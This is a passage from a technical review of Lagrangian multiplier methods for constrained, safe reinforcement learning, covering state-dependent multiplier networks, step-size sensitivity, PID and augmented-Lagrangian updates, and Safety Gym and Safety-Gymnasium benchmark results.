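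In the Safety Gym tests, at most 10% of actions could be dangerous, which corresponds to a discounted limit of d = 10 at γ = 0.99. An episode counts as dangerous if more than 10% of its actions are dangerous. TRPO-Lagrangian in the table is built on trust region policy optimization, the predecessor of PPO.

| Method | PointButton: dangerous episodes per 100 | Dangerous actions | Return | CarGoal: dangerous episodes per 100 | Dangerous actions | Return |
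|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAC | 3 | 6.4% | 17.1 | 8 | 6.1% | 7.5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 52 | 10.5% | 18.8 | 69 | 12.3% | 12.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 66 | 11.1% | 20.5 | 47 | 9.8% | 11.0 |
| CPO | 73 | 13.2% | 25.7 | 77 | 16.7% | 18.6 |

On CarGoal, PPO-Lagrangian met the 10% limit on average, but almost half of its episodes exceeded that limit. FAC's improvement is large, but part of it may come from FAC's policy being more cautious overall. FAC averaged about 6%, and Ma and colleagues did not test whether a single multiplier with a limit of 6% would do as well.

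On three speed-limited robots, FAC earned more reward than all the baselines, for example 2,121 on Ant against 2,017 for TRPO-Lagrangian. Ma and colleagues also state a theorem that constraining every state gives at least as much reward as constraining only the average. This contradicts another of their theorems, that when every starting state is feasible, any policy that meets the limit at each state also meets it on average. The stricter problem therefore allows fewer policies, so its optimum cannot be better. The error is in a lemma where they claim that minimising a convex function over one of its variables leaves a concave function of the other, when it actually leaves a convex one. FAC's higher rewards must have another source, such as off-policy learning, which none of the baselines used.

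Ma and colleagues acknowledge that FAC still oscillates and is sensitive to how the multiplier network is updated.

### Constraining the worst future violation

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a different feasibility function, the worst value of h that the agent will ever reach:

V_h(s) = max_t h(s_t), which satisfies V_h(s) = max(h(s), V_h(s′)).

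The idea comes from reachability analysis, a branch of control theory that computes which states a system can be kept out of. Unlike the cost value function, V_h can be negative. If a car's smallest margin over the required distance is 3 metres, V_h = −3, so λ(s) can fall at safe states without any added tolerance. At infeasible states λ(s) still grows without bound, so the method, RCRL, caps it at a large λ_max.

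The proof that RCRL converges to a local optimum uses the same slow-multiplier argument used by Borkar and by Tessler et al. The proof assumes finitely many states and a deterministic environment, but the experiments use continuous states.

In one experiment, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle whose top and bottom lay outside the permitted range of heights. Over five runs, RCRL learned to stay within the range and tracked the circle closely where the circle lay inside it. SAC-Lagrangian earned more reward but left the range. RCRL's multiplier network was updated in very small steps. Its initial step size was 0.0000006, 500 times smaller than that of SAC-Lagrangian's single multiplier, though the two are not directly comparable because one changes network weights and the other changes λ itself.

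*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) argues that V_h gives a weak training signal. If an agent hits two small obstacles and then a large one, learning to avoid the small ones does not change V_h at the starting state. RCRL also does not guarantee that an agent in an infeasible state will return to safety, even when it could, and it does not apply to random environments.

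Their method, RESPO, estimates φ(s), the probability that the agent will ever enter an unsafe state. It then maximises

V_r(s)(1 − φ*(s)) − V_c(s)φ*(s),

where φ* is the probability under the safest policy. If even that policy has a 30% chance of a violation, reward gets a weight of 0.7 and cost a weight of 0.3. Where φ* is zero, the policy must also keep V_c at zero. V_c counts every violation, so avoiding the small obstacles now improves the objective. Ganai and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, with γ close enough to 1, the optimal policy returns to safety whenever some policy can. They also prove that training converges to a local optimum, but *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, points out that this holds only as far as λ allows, since λ is finite in practice.

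### Why a network makes the oscillation worse

A multiplier network lags behind the policy just as a single multiplier does, and its updates also change λ in the wrong places. To first order, a gradient step on the weights changes the multiplier at state s′ by

η_λ Σ_s F(s) k(s, s′), where k(s, s′) = ∇_w λ(s) · ∇_w λ(s′).

A true dual step would change the multiplier at s′ only by η_λF(s′). The network multiplies that change by k(s′, s′) and adds the effects of violations at every other state in the batch.

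If one state is 0.6 over its limit and a neighbouring state is 0.4 below, separate multipliers with η_λ = 0.1 would change by +0.06 and −0.04. If k is 1 for each state with itself and 0.8 between the two, the changes become +0.028 and +0.008. The penalty at the unsafe state then rises by less than half as much as it would with separate multipliers, and the penalty at the safe state rises when it should fall.

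The May 2026 paper adds that multiplier networks can forget penalties they have learned. Once the policy learns to avoid a hazard, recent data contain fewer states near it, and training on other states can erase the penalty there. The policy can then return to the hazard without being penalized.

### The augmented Lagrangian multiplier network

The paper's method, ALaM, combines a quadratic penalty at each state with a different way of training the network. The policy uses the effective multiplier max(0, λ(s) + σF(s)), as in the scalar augmented Lagrangian. Because the penalty applies to each state separately, safe states cannot cancel out unsafe ones. The network then learns by regression, minimising the squared difference between λ_w(s) and the target

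max(0, λ(s) + σF(s)).

The first regression step points in the same direction as FAC's gradient step wherever the target is positive, because the target minus the current multiplier is then σF(s). Later steps correct the spillover. With the two neighbouring states and fixed targets 0.06 above and 0.04 below the current multipliers, five regression steps of size 0.5 change λ by about +0.03 and −0.01. Both changes now have the right sign but are still too small.

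This benefit depends on holding the target fixed. In the paper's loss for its practical algorithm, the target contains the current network's output. If the target is recomputed at each step, it changes with the network, and the update is again gradient ascent except where the target is zero.

ALaM increases its penalty coefficient σ by 1% whenever the root mean square of max(F(s), −λ(s)/σ) over a batch exceeds 1/σ. APPO uses a similar test for its single multiplier, but ALaM also caps σ, at 5 in the experiments, to keep gradients from becoming too large. Growing σ from 1 to 5 takes 162 increases. The multiplier network gets five regression steps after every 200 policy steps, so those increases take at least 32,000 policy steps.

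#### The convergence theorem

The theorem assumes that total reward is a concave function of the policy and that F(s) is a convex function of the policy at every state. Both are also assumed to be bounded and to satisfy a strong form of continuity. The theorem further assumes that each round finds the exact best policy for the augmented Lagrangian and that the network fits its target exactly.

Under these assumptions each round is a proximal step on the dual function, as with a single multiplier. For any optimal multiplier function λ*,

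‖λ_{k+1} − λ*‖² ≤ ‖λ_k − λ*‖² − ‖λ_{k+1} − λ_k‖².

The distance to λ* never increases, and the changes from round to round shrink to zero. Where the target is positive, F equals the change in λ divided by σ, so violations there vanish too. The paper concludes that λ converges weakly to an optimal multiplier function and every weak limit point of the policies is optimal. Weak convergence means the average of λ over any fixed region converges, though its value at a single state may not. The theorem gives no convergence rate.

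The convexity assumption is hard to satisfy. Even the two-room example violates it, because its cost, p1 × p2, is not convex. Using occupancy measures usually restores convexity, but the paper notes that they are difficult to use with infinitely many constraints. One obstacle is that each starting state has its own occupancy measure. Averaging two policies' measures for each starting state can require different action probabilities in the same room, depending on where the run began.

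The proof also needs a finite optimal multiplier to exist, which the theorem's assumptions do not guarantee. For example, maximising p between 0 and 1 subject to p² ≤ 0 satisfies every assumption, but for λ above ½ the dual function is 1/(4λ), which falls toward 0 as λ grows but never reaches it. The same problem arises if any starting state is infeasible, so the theorem does not cover the states that a large multiplier is supposed to identify.

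#### The experiments

The paper tests ALaM with SAC on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and 4 million environment steps each. The baselines include SAC combined with a single multiplier, a PID controller, APPO's augmented Lagrangian, and FAC's multiplier network. Using SAC for all of these removes the confound in FAC's own experiments.

ALaM had the best combination of reward and cost on average across the eight tasks. The single multiplier and FAC's network oscillated strongly. PID control and the scalar augmented Lagrangian were steadier but often got less reward. On the difficult button tasks, the baselines either far exceeded the cost limit or became too cautious. The paper plots these results without listing final scores. Its overall comparison rescales each task by the best and worst results, which hides how large the differences are.

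An ablation replaced regression with gradient ascent and kept the quadratic penalty. Training oscillated more, and both reward and safety were worse, so the penalty alone does not explain the improvement.

### When a single multiplier is enough

*EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports good results without a multiplier network, even though its theory calls for a multiplier that depends on both state and action. If an agent has a 1% chance of failure at every step, it will almost certainly fail eventually, so a probability like RESPO's φ is 1 everywhere and does not distinguish safer states from more dangerous ones. EigenSafe instead learns the factor by which the probability of survival shrinks per step, 0.99 in this case, and a score ψ(s, a) for the relative safety of each action. The constraint requires the expected score at the next step to be at least a target factor times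 the current score, for every state and action.

Jang and colleagues used a single positive number as the multiplier in their implementation and found that it grew large enough to enforce the constraints. On four simulated tasks with four seeds each, EigenSafe balanced reward and time to first failure better than RESPO and two other baselines. They report no comparison with a multiplier network.

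A detail of their objective may explain why one multiplier worked. It gives a transition at most 0.001 of credit for exceeding the safety requirement, so safe states can hardly offset unsafe ones. In the two-sided example, penalizing max(0, p − 0.4) on each side with the same weight gives p = 0.4 on both, as long as the weight is above 1, the larger of the two multipliers. The ordinary Lagrangian with one multiplier gives 0.8 and 0 because slack on one side cancels the violation on the other. Much of the problem with a single multiplier therefore comes from averaging violations. However, a single weight must be large enough for the most demanding state, and a very large weight can make updates overshoot, as with P3O's linear penalty. It also doesn't identify which states are dangerous.

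### Using λ(s) as a danger signal

The evidence that λ(s) identifies dangerous states is mostly visual. Ma and colleagues show an episode in which a robot meets moving blocks. The multiplier is above the threshold while the robot waits for them to pass, finite while it steers around an obstacle, and zero on the clear path to its target. RCRL's learned feasible set closely matched the exact one for a simple moving mass, but that test used V_h, not the multiplier.

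The May 2026 paper maps λ(s) around obstacles at different speeds. ALaM's multipliers rise with speed in the area around an obstacle, which makes sense because a faster agent needs more room to brake. Inside the obstacle they fall with speed because a faster agent leaves sooner. In theory, the multipliers inside should be infinite, since every state there is infeasible. After limited training, they reflect how much violation the network has accumulated, so their size roughly measures harm. FAC's network gave almost uniformly high values at high speed.

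*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* applies a multiplier network to motorway driving. A multiplier λ(s) of zero indicates a safe state, a finite value a borderline one, and a very large value an unsafe one. The multiplier is used only to train the policy. The trained policy then proposes a trajectory, which a conventional planner refines. The table shows the share of 1,000 simulated episodes that ended in a collision or with the car leaving the road.

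| Traffic | Policy alone | Planner alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 30.8% | 62.5% | 21.5% |
| Dense | 54.0% | 78.8% | 35.3% |

The combination was the safest in both conditions, though it still failed in more than a fifth of episodes in light traffic. The experiment did not include a policy trained with a single multiplier or a test of whether high values of λ(s) preceded the failures.

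## Sensitivity to step sizes, update frequency and cost scale

Even a single multiplier needs a step size, a starting value, a rule for when to update it, and usually a cap. Good choices depend on the units of reward and cost, so settings that work on one task can fail on another that differs only in scale.

### How units change the multiplier

In the one-state example with η_λ = 0.1, λ takes at least 17 updates to rise from 0 to λ* = 1. Multiplying all rewards by 10 leaves the best policy at p = 0.4 but raises λ* to 10, so λ now takes at least 167 updates to reach it. The policy breaks the limit for most of that time.

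Changing the units of cost has a larger effect. Multiplying both the cost and the limit by k divides λ* by k and makes every violation k times as large, so λ approaches its target k² times as fast. At k = 10, the first update at p = 1 takes λ to 0.6, six times the new λ* of 0.1. At k = 0.1, λ takes at least 1,667 updates to reach λ*. Recording energy in joules instead of kilojoules would multiply the speed by a million.

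With both step sizes at 0.1, raising k from 1 to 10 also shortens the oscillation cycle from 63 updates to 6. Above k = 20, alternating updates diverge unless something bounds the variables.

If a change of units multiplies costs by k, the user has to divide η_λ by k² to restore the original behaviour. After multiplying rewards by 10, η_λ has to be 10 times as large and the policy step a tenth as large. The policy step needs no correction if Adam updates the policy, because Adam divides gradients by their typical size. If Adam also updates the multiplier, λ moves by about η_λ per update regardless of the size of the violation, so changing the cost units changes the effective speed by a factor of k instead of k².

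*Goal-Oriented Bundle Management and Flow Control for Deep-Space Communications via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each violation by a fixed scale before updating λ. This leaves the constraint unchanged but only partly corrects for the cost's units. If a change of units multiplies the cost by k, dividing the violation by k makes λ rise at its original speed, but its target value is now k times smaller. Dividing by k² would fully cancel the change.

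### Starting values and caps

Starting λ at zero causes the early overshoot, but starting it too high can waste more time. In the one-state example, λ falls by at most 0.04 per update at η_λ = 0.1, so a run that starts at λ = 10 collects almost no reward for about 225 updates. *RECREG* (2026) starts λ at 10 or 100 in a PPO-Lagrangian baseline, with η_λ = 0.01. In the example, those settings would extend the low-reward period to 2,250 or 24,750 updates. These starting values may suit tasks with other units, but they are far above the 0.001 that many experiments use.

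Belouadah and colleagues tried four starting values and four step sizes with both CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian. PPO-Lagrangian was more sensitive to both. High starting values often made it overcautious, and low ones could cause long violations or oscillation. Changing the step size η_λ affected how much the cost oscillated. CSPO reached similar final results for starting values from 0.001 to 0.05, but at 0.1 it stayed well below the cost limit and earned less reward.

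A starting value of λ = 0.1 can carry different weight in different methods. CSPO's objective, as the paper writes it, divides the cost advantage by 1 − γ but not the reward advantage, so at γ = 0.99, λ = 0.1 gives cost 10 times the weight of reward. PPO-Lagrangian in its usual form has no such factor, so equal starting values may not be a fair comparison. It is also odd that the effect lasted, because at η_λ = 0.035 the dual update would bring λ from 0.1 to zero in one update if the cost were 3 units below its limit. The policy may have become cautious early and stayed that way.

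Whether a cap on λ is high enough also depends on units. A cap of 2.5 is safe in the one-state example, but if rewards are 10 times as large, it is only a quarter of λ*. Lamb and colleagues cap their multipliers at 1 or ½, depending on the training objective, and acknowledge that an agent can keep overspending too often once λ reaches the cap.

Capping the stored multiplier λ, not just the weight in the objective, lets the weight fall as soon as overspending does. If the one-state program caps only the weight, at 1.5, while the stored λ has reached 5, then with η_λ = 0.1 the weight stays at 1.5 for 88 updates after the policy becomes completely safe. If the program caps λ itself, the weight starts falling at once and reaches 1 in 13 updates.

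Kwon and colleagues set the multiplier cap for A-Lag by experiment. They tried fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and chose the largest value up to which the agent kept more than 75% of its reward. The resulting caps ranged from 1 in a simple grid task to 30 for the Ant robot. They also measured violations relative to the largest budget and set the step size equal to the cap, so one experiment determined both settings. This rule protects reward but does not ensure that the cap is high enough to enforce the budget.

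*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that λ can become very large and destabilise learning when an agent takes a long time to discover how to satisfy a constraint. Instead of capping λ, it gives reward and cost weights that add up to 1. With one constraint, the weight of cost relative to reward is e^(z − a), where z is adjusted during training and a is fixed. If λ* is ten times larger, z has to rise by only 2.3.

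However, the optimisation problem as stated has a different solution. Changing z also changes the weight on reward, so minimising over z selects the smaller of the reward and the unused cost allowance. The best policy in the one-state example would then be p = 0.2, where the two are equal. Updating z from the violation alone avoids this error.

### How often to update λ, and from what data

Published experiments differ widely in how much the policy can change between multiplier updates. Stooke and colleagues take 8 gradient steps on the policy per multiplier update. Belouadah and colleagues' settings for PPO-Lagrangian allow about 390, and the settings in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) allow 12,500. *A Constrained RL Approach for Cost-Efficient Delivery of Latency-Sensitive Applications* (2026) makes the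 interval an explicit setting, V, and updates the multiplier once after every V training episodes.

In the one-state example, taking 10 policy steps per multiplier step has the same effect as making the policy step 10 times as large. With both step sizes at 0.1, the cycle shortens to about 20 multiplier updates, which include 200 policy steps, and the swing in p becomes about three times as large as the swing in λ. PPO's clipping weakens this effect. Many implementations also stop the policy steps when the KL divergence from the old policy passes a threshold. In these implementations, the clipping range and the KL threshold matter more than the nominal number of steps.

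The order of the updates matters too. PPO-Lagrangian updates λ before the policy, so its updates alternate. The deep-space paper updates λ after the policy, using costs that the old policy incurred, and CSPO's pseudocode does the same. These updates are simultaneous, which makes the swing in the one-state example grow by 0.5% per round instead of staying constant. CSPO's quadratic penalty can add enough damping to outweigh this growth, but a plain Lagrangian method lacks that damping.

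λ can be updated more often without becoming noisier if η_λ is reduced in proportion. If the policy stays the same and λ stays above zero, one update from the average of 10 episodes at η_λ = 0.1 changes λ by the same total as updating after each of those episodes at η_λ = 0.01. The noise depends on the step size per episode, which is 0.01 in both cases, but the smaller, more frequent updates can react sooner.

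When λ is near zero, noise pushes it upwards because the floor at zero cuts off only the downward errors. With one episode per update and η_λ = 0.1, a policy held at p = 0.3 would have an average λ of about 0.09, even though the policy is safely below the limit.

Averaging the cost over old data reduces noise but makes the multiplier λ respond later to changes in the policy. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which trains language models to be helpful while limiting harmful answers, estimates the current cost with a moving average. Lamb and colleagues use the raw estimate from each batch so that λ responds only to the current policy.

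According to Moskovitz and colleagues, RC-D4PG, an off-policy version of RCPO, keeps a separate buffer of episode costs from throughout training. Suppose this buffer holds 1,000 one-state episodes at p = 1 and the policy then drops to p = 0. The average cost in the buffer stays above the limit for another 1,500 episodes, and λ keeps rising throughout.

A cost critic avoids this delay but can introduce bias. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) found that the critic's bias prevented its agents from learning safe policies when the critic also set λ. A standard correction for biased critics did not help, so the final method updates λ from the measured cost of each training episode.

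### Fixed and adaptive multipliers on four tasks

Spoor and colleagues measured how much the choice of λ affects reward and cost. They used four Safety Gymnasium tasks, each with a cost limit of 25, in which a simple point robot has to circle, reach goals, press buttons or push a box. For each task, they trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ and 10 random seeds per value, for 10 million steps each. They plotted the reward and cost from the last 5% of training against λ, and took λ* to be the value where the cost curve crosses 25.

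λ* rose from Circle1 to Goal1 to Button1 as the tasks got harder, but fell on Push1, the hardest task. Reward dropped when λ was above λ*, so only values near λ* gave high reward within the limit. Spoor and colleagues conclude that the profiles offer no general rule for choosing λ. They did not normalise rewards, so some of the variation in λ* may come from the units alone.

The adaptive multiplier started at 0.001 with η_λ = 0.035. It matched the best fixed value on Circle1 and Goal1 and led to higher reward on Button1 and Push1. Agents trained with a fixed λ* were cautious from the start and gained reward slowly, while those trained with an adaptive λ first learned to earn reward and then reduced their cost. A low penalty early in training may therefore help an agent learn a difficult task. Training on Push1 had not fully converged, so the higher reward there may reflect faster learning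 rather than better final performance.

Another of their results suggests a second explanation. Across cost limits from 10 to 200, reward rose almost linearly with cost on all four tasks. In the one-state example, where the relation is exactly linear, a fixed λ selects p = 0 or p = 1, neither of which is the solution. A fixed λ may also hold the cost at 25 poorly on these tasks, and an average cost of 25 over 10 seeds could include runs well above and well below 25.

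Spoor and colleagues also compared the usual gradient update with a PI controller, using six seeds. The table shows the best reward within the limit and the share of time steps over the limit after the cost first fell to 25.

| Task | Best reward: gradient | Best reward: PI | Over the limit: gradient | Over the limit: PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle1 | 46.99 | 47.82 | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Goal1 | 18.76 | Never reached the limit | 47.3% | Never reached the limit |
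| Button1 | 5.23 | 4.17 | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push1 | 3.04 | 3.63 | 20.8% | 2.2% |

PI control made λ smoother on every task but reduced violations on only two. The violation count favours slow controllers because it excludes the period before the cost first reaches the limit. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control needs careful tuning and acknowledge that they tried only one set of gains (K_P = K_I = 0.0001, K_D = 0).

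Those gains were very small. With a steady violation of 25, the integral term adds 0.0025 to λ per update, so λ would take 2,000 updates, or 40 million environment steps, to reach 5. The gradient update would add 0.875 as the paper writes it and about 0.035 with Adam, which is still 14 times as much as the PI controller adds. This may well be why the PI controller never reached the limit on Goal1, where the fixed multipliers went up to 7.5.

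The proportional term was also too weak to test the damping that Stooke and colleagues found with K_P at 0.25 and 1. They had scaled costs by 1/10, so by the k² rule their gains could be equivalent to gains 100 times smaller on unscaled costs. Even after that adjustment, their proportional gains were at least 25 times as large as the one in this comparison. The smoother λ probably came mainly from slow integration, so the results are weak evidence about well-tuned PI control.

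### Rescaling gradients and advantages

Stooke and colleagues proposed a way to make one set of gains work across reward scales. Their method multiplies the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradient lengths,

β = ‖∇J_r‖ / ‖∇J_c‖,

and updates the policy along

(1 − u)∇J_r − uβ∇J_c, with u = λ/(1 + λ).

At λ = 1, reward and cost then influence the policy equally. The optimal multiplier is also 1, because when the limit binds at a solution, ∇J_r equals the original λ* times ∇J_c, so β equals the original λ*. In the one-state example, λ = 1 balances the two gradients whatever the units of reward and cost. The violation used to update λ still grows with k, so the method removes the effect of reward units on the multiplier but only one of the two factors of k.

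The rescaling was tested on Safety Gym's PointGoal1 task with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. Without rescaling, the run with tenfold rewards behaved as if the gains had been divided by 10, and λ had not settled by the end. With rescaling, costs, rewards and multipliers followed nearly the same curves at all three scales. Tests with integral control alone, including some on the four-legged Doggo robot, gave similar results. A variant that measured how far a reward-only step and a cost-only step would each move the action probabilities also worked, but its curves matched less closely.

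The ratio weakens the cost penalty when the reward gradient is small. An agent that has already reached its best unconstrained reward has ∇J_r = 0, so β is zero and the penalty vanishes at any λ. Noise and smoothing would keep β above zero in practice, but an agent pre-trained without a constraint could be slow to start reducing its cost.

Another option is to normalise rewards and costs, and it matters whether this is done before or after combining them. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method for training language models without a critic, samples several answers to the same query, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) recommends standardising reward and cost separately before combining them with λ. *SafeDojo* (2026) does the same for robot policies built on vision-language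 models.

The one-state example shows the problem with normalizing only after combining reward and cost. Action A has a combined value of 1 − λ and action B has zero. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of this difference, so A gets the same advantage at λ = 0.99 as at λ = 0. The policy update therefore stays at full size until λ passes 1, then reverses direction at full size.

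Separate standardisation avoids that jump but discards information about which queries offer the most reward per unit of cost. In the two-sided example, A earns 1 on the left and 0.5 on the right, at the same cost. Separate standardisation makes A look equally good on both sides, so an agent that starts with equal probabilities would settle at p = 0.4 on both and earn 0.3, although it could earn 0.4 by choosing A only on the left.

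Dividing the objective by 1 + λ can also change the weight of terms that belong to neither reward nor cost. *Safe RLHF* penalises the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. If this penalty were part of the reward alone, its weight would fall to a tenth at λ = 9. The method therefore splits the penalty evenly between reward and cost, which keeps its weight constant.

### Learning the step size

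Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, let the program adjust η_λ during training. Their method, MetaL, builds on RC-D4PG, whose single critic learns the value of r − λc. It writes the step size as η_λ = α e^m, with α fixed, and repeats four steps:

1. Update λ with the current step size, using an episode cost from the buffer.
2. Update the critic and the policy on one part of a data batch, using the new λ.
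3. Measure the critic's squared prediction error on the rest of the batch.
4. Change m in the direction that would have made this error smaller.

The last step is possible because the error depends on λ, which depends on m. A derivative taken through an earlier update like this is called a meta-gradient. If the critic's prediction was too low during a violation, a larger λ would have brought the target closer to the prediction, so m rises; m falls if the prediction was too high.

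The critic's loss in step 3 does not measure safety or reward, so reducing it does not directly make MetaL satisfy the constraint. Calian and colleagues intend MetaL for soft constraints, which an agent may violate but is penalized for violating. They also tried the policy's loss in place of the critic's, and it gave the worst results.

MetaL was tested on four simulated control tasks with several cost limits, some of which no agent could meet. The score was the reward minus 1,000 times any amount by which the average cost exceeded the limit.

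| Method | Score | Reward | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 433 | 928 | 0.49 |
| MetaL | 678 | 921 | 0.24 |
| RC-D4PG | 479 | 648 | 0.17 |
| Fixed λ = 0.1 | 641 | 907 | 0.27 |
| Fixed λ = 1 | 512 | 684 | 0.17 |
| Fixed λ = 10 | 209 | 385 | 0.18 |
| Fixed λ = 100 | 119 | 315 | 0.20 |

MetaL had the best score, but it violated the limits more than RC-D4PG did. RC-D4PG would have ranked above MetaL if the score had weighted overshoot by more than about 3,700 instead of 1,000. A fixed λ of 0.1 came within 6% of MetaL's score, although it failed completely on the humanoid task in one setting.

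MetaL helped most clearly when the limit was impossible to meet. On one such cart-pole task, RC-D4PG kept optimizing for the constraint and its reward collapsed. MetaL's step size shrank almost to zero, so λ stopped changing and the agent still earned a reasonable reward. Shrinking the step size this way could be harmful if the limit is achievable but the agent needs a long time to learn how to meet it. MetaL also has a step size for m, so it still requires some tuning.

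Other methods reduce the tuning. Sohrabi and colleagues found that a larger proportional gain widens the range of workable integral gains. Structural Dual Adaptation, by Yu and colleagues, avoids incremental dual steps, but its constant β still depends on the units.

### Why theoretical step sizes give little guidance

The proof for natural policy gradients by Ding and colleagues sets η_λ = 2(1−γ)/√T for T updates. A run of 10 million steps with 20,000 steps per update, as in the fixed-multiplier study, has T = 500, so at γ = 0.99 the formula gives η_λ = 0.0009. If an agent incurs 50 units of cost per episode against a limit of 25, the discounted violation is about 2.5, and λ could rise by only about 1.1 over the whole run. The theorem's guarantee would not be useful either, because its bound on the reward gap would be about 3,100, while total reward cannot exceed 100.

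Some theorems specify how the step size should shrink but not how large it should be. Jeong and colleagues analyse a step of β/√K for K training episodes, where β can be any positive number, so a user has to choose it by experiment. They also assume that every policy update comes within a bounded distance of the best policy for the current multipliers.

Other results depend on constants that nobody knows for a neural network. CSPO's bound on the number of updates is proportional to L³G²λ_max²/ε⁶, where L limits how fast the gradient can change and G limits its size. Both L and G grow with the cap λ_max, so doubling the cap can multiply the bound by as much as 128.

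Experiments often depart from the theory. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) relies on shrinking step sizes for convergence to λ*, but its experiments use a constant step, which leaves a bounded error in λ. The slow-multiplier proofs cover the limit where step-size ratios go to zero, and do not establish which ratio is small enough for a run of 500 updates.

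A rough calculation can help in choosing a first value for η_λ. Under the plain dual update, λ rises by about η_λ times the typical violation at each update. If early violations are around 25 and λ* could be as high as 10, η_λ = 0.008 lets λ reach 10 in 50 updates. By the same calculation, an integral gain of 0.0001 is probably too small, because it could raise λ by only 1.25 in 500 updates.

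## Benchmark results for Lagrangian algorithms

A benchmark runs several algorithms on the same tasks, usually keeping each algorithm's settings fixed across tasks. Good multiplier settings depend on the task, so a benchmark score reflects both the algorithm and how well its settings suit the task. The score may also fail to distinguish whether the final policy meets the cost limit, how much cost the agent incurred during training, and how much reward it gave up.

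### Safety Gym

Safety Gym has 18 constrained tasks, in which one of three robots (Point, Car or the four-legged Doggo) must reach goals, press buttons or push a box at one of two difficulty levels. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe route. Each step with an unsafe event, such as entering a hazard zone, adds 1 to the episode's cost. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at 25 per episode.

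The benchmark measured the final policy's reward, its cost above the limit, and the average cost per step throughout training. The table gives averages over the 18 tasks, with three seeds each, as multiples of the result for unconstrained PPO. CPO stands for constrained policy optimization.

| Algorithm | Final reward | Final violation | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
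| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of the excess cost. CPO removed only about 40% of it but earned more than twice as much reward. Ray and colleagues judged CPO the worse method because they rank any policy that exceeds the cost limit below any that meets it.

CPO earned more reward than TRPO-Lagrangian mostly by incurring more cost. Running the TRPO policy in 51% of episodes and the TRPO-Lagrangian policy in the rest would give an average violation no higher than CPO's and a reward of about 0.72, not far below CPO's 0.78. So CPO traded reward against cost reasonably well, but it did not enforce the limit. Ray and colleagues attribute this failure to approximation errors in its policy steps. They left out a learned failure predictor that the original CPO experiments used,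 and they tuned every algorithm by hand, so the comparison may not show CPO at its best.

Meeting the limit reduced PPO-Lagrangian's reward to 35% of PPO's on the easier tasks and 13% on the harder ones. PPO-Lagrangian earned no reward on the Doggo tasks, although unconstrained PPO learned to walk and scored well.

Unsafe steps during training fell to about a quarter of PPO's, but the absolute numbers are still large. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, so a run that stayed exactly at the limit throughout would include 250,000 unsafe steps. Doggo trained ten times as long, so its figure would be 2.5 million. So many unsafe steps may be acceptable in a simulator, but hardly on a physical robot.

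### Safety-Gymnasium and SafePO

In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added two robots (Ant and Racecar), tasks that reward circling inside a boundary, and a set of speed-limited robots. They tested 16 algorithms from their SafePO library on 54 environments, again with a limit of 25. The table below shows how often the published scores of four of these algorithms met the limit on the 20 easier navigation tasks and six speed-limited robots. Rewards are again multiples of PPO's.

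| | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | PID | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: within the limit | 14 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Navigation: at most 10% over | 14 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Navigation: median reward | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Speed: within the limit | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Speed: median reward | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

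TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO met the limit equally often here and earned similar rewards, unlike in Safety Gym, where there was a clear gap between them.

PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit most often on the 14 navigation tasks, but on half of them it earned less than 15% of PPO's reward. A robot that never moved would also meet the limit on most of these tasks. On the circle task with Doggo, a walking robot, PPO-Lagrangian kept 77% of PPO's reward at less than half the permitted cost, so the difficulty of training walking robots under a constraint does not alone explain the low rewards.

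Across 40 navigation tasks, including the harder versions, PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit on 25. On some of the others, it exceeded the limit and also earned little reward. On the harder Racecar goal task, for example, it earned a reward of 0.08, compared with 9.61 for PPO, and still had a cost of 54.

The tasks with speed-limited robots were much easier. On these, PPO-Lagrangian had 98% lower cost than PPO and 45% lower reward. Ji and colleagues write that all the safe algorithms met the limit on these tasks, but their scores include exceptions: PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 27.7 on Swimmer, and TRPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 59.9 on Humanoid.

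During training, PPO-Lagrangian spent more time than CPO both far above and far below the limit. PID control reduced the time spent far above it, as expected from the damping argument, but its final navigation policies stayed within the limit on fewer tasks and earned less reward than PPO-Lagrangian's.

Ji and colleagues also split robots into parts controlled by separate agents. The Lagrangian version of multi-agent PPO kept its cost within the limit of 25 on seven of eight such tasks, and below 1 on six of them. It updated its multiplier using plain gradient steps with a step size of 0.78, while the single-agent version used Adam with a step size of 0.035. The multi-agent version may have stayed so far below the limit because its step size was too large.

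### HASARD

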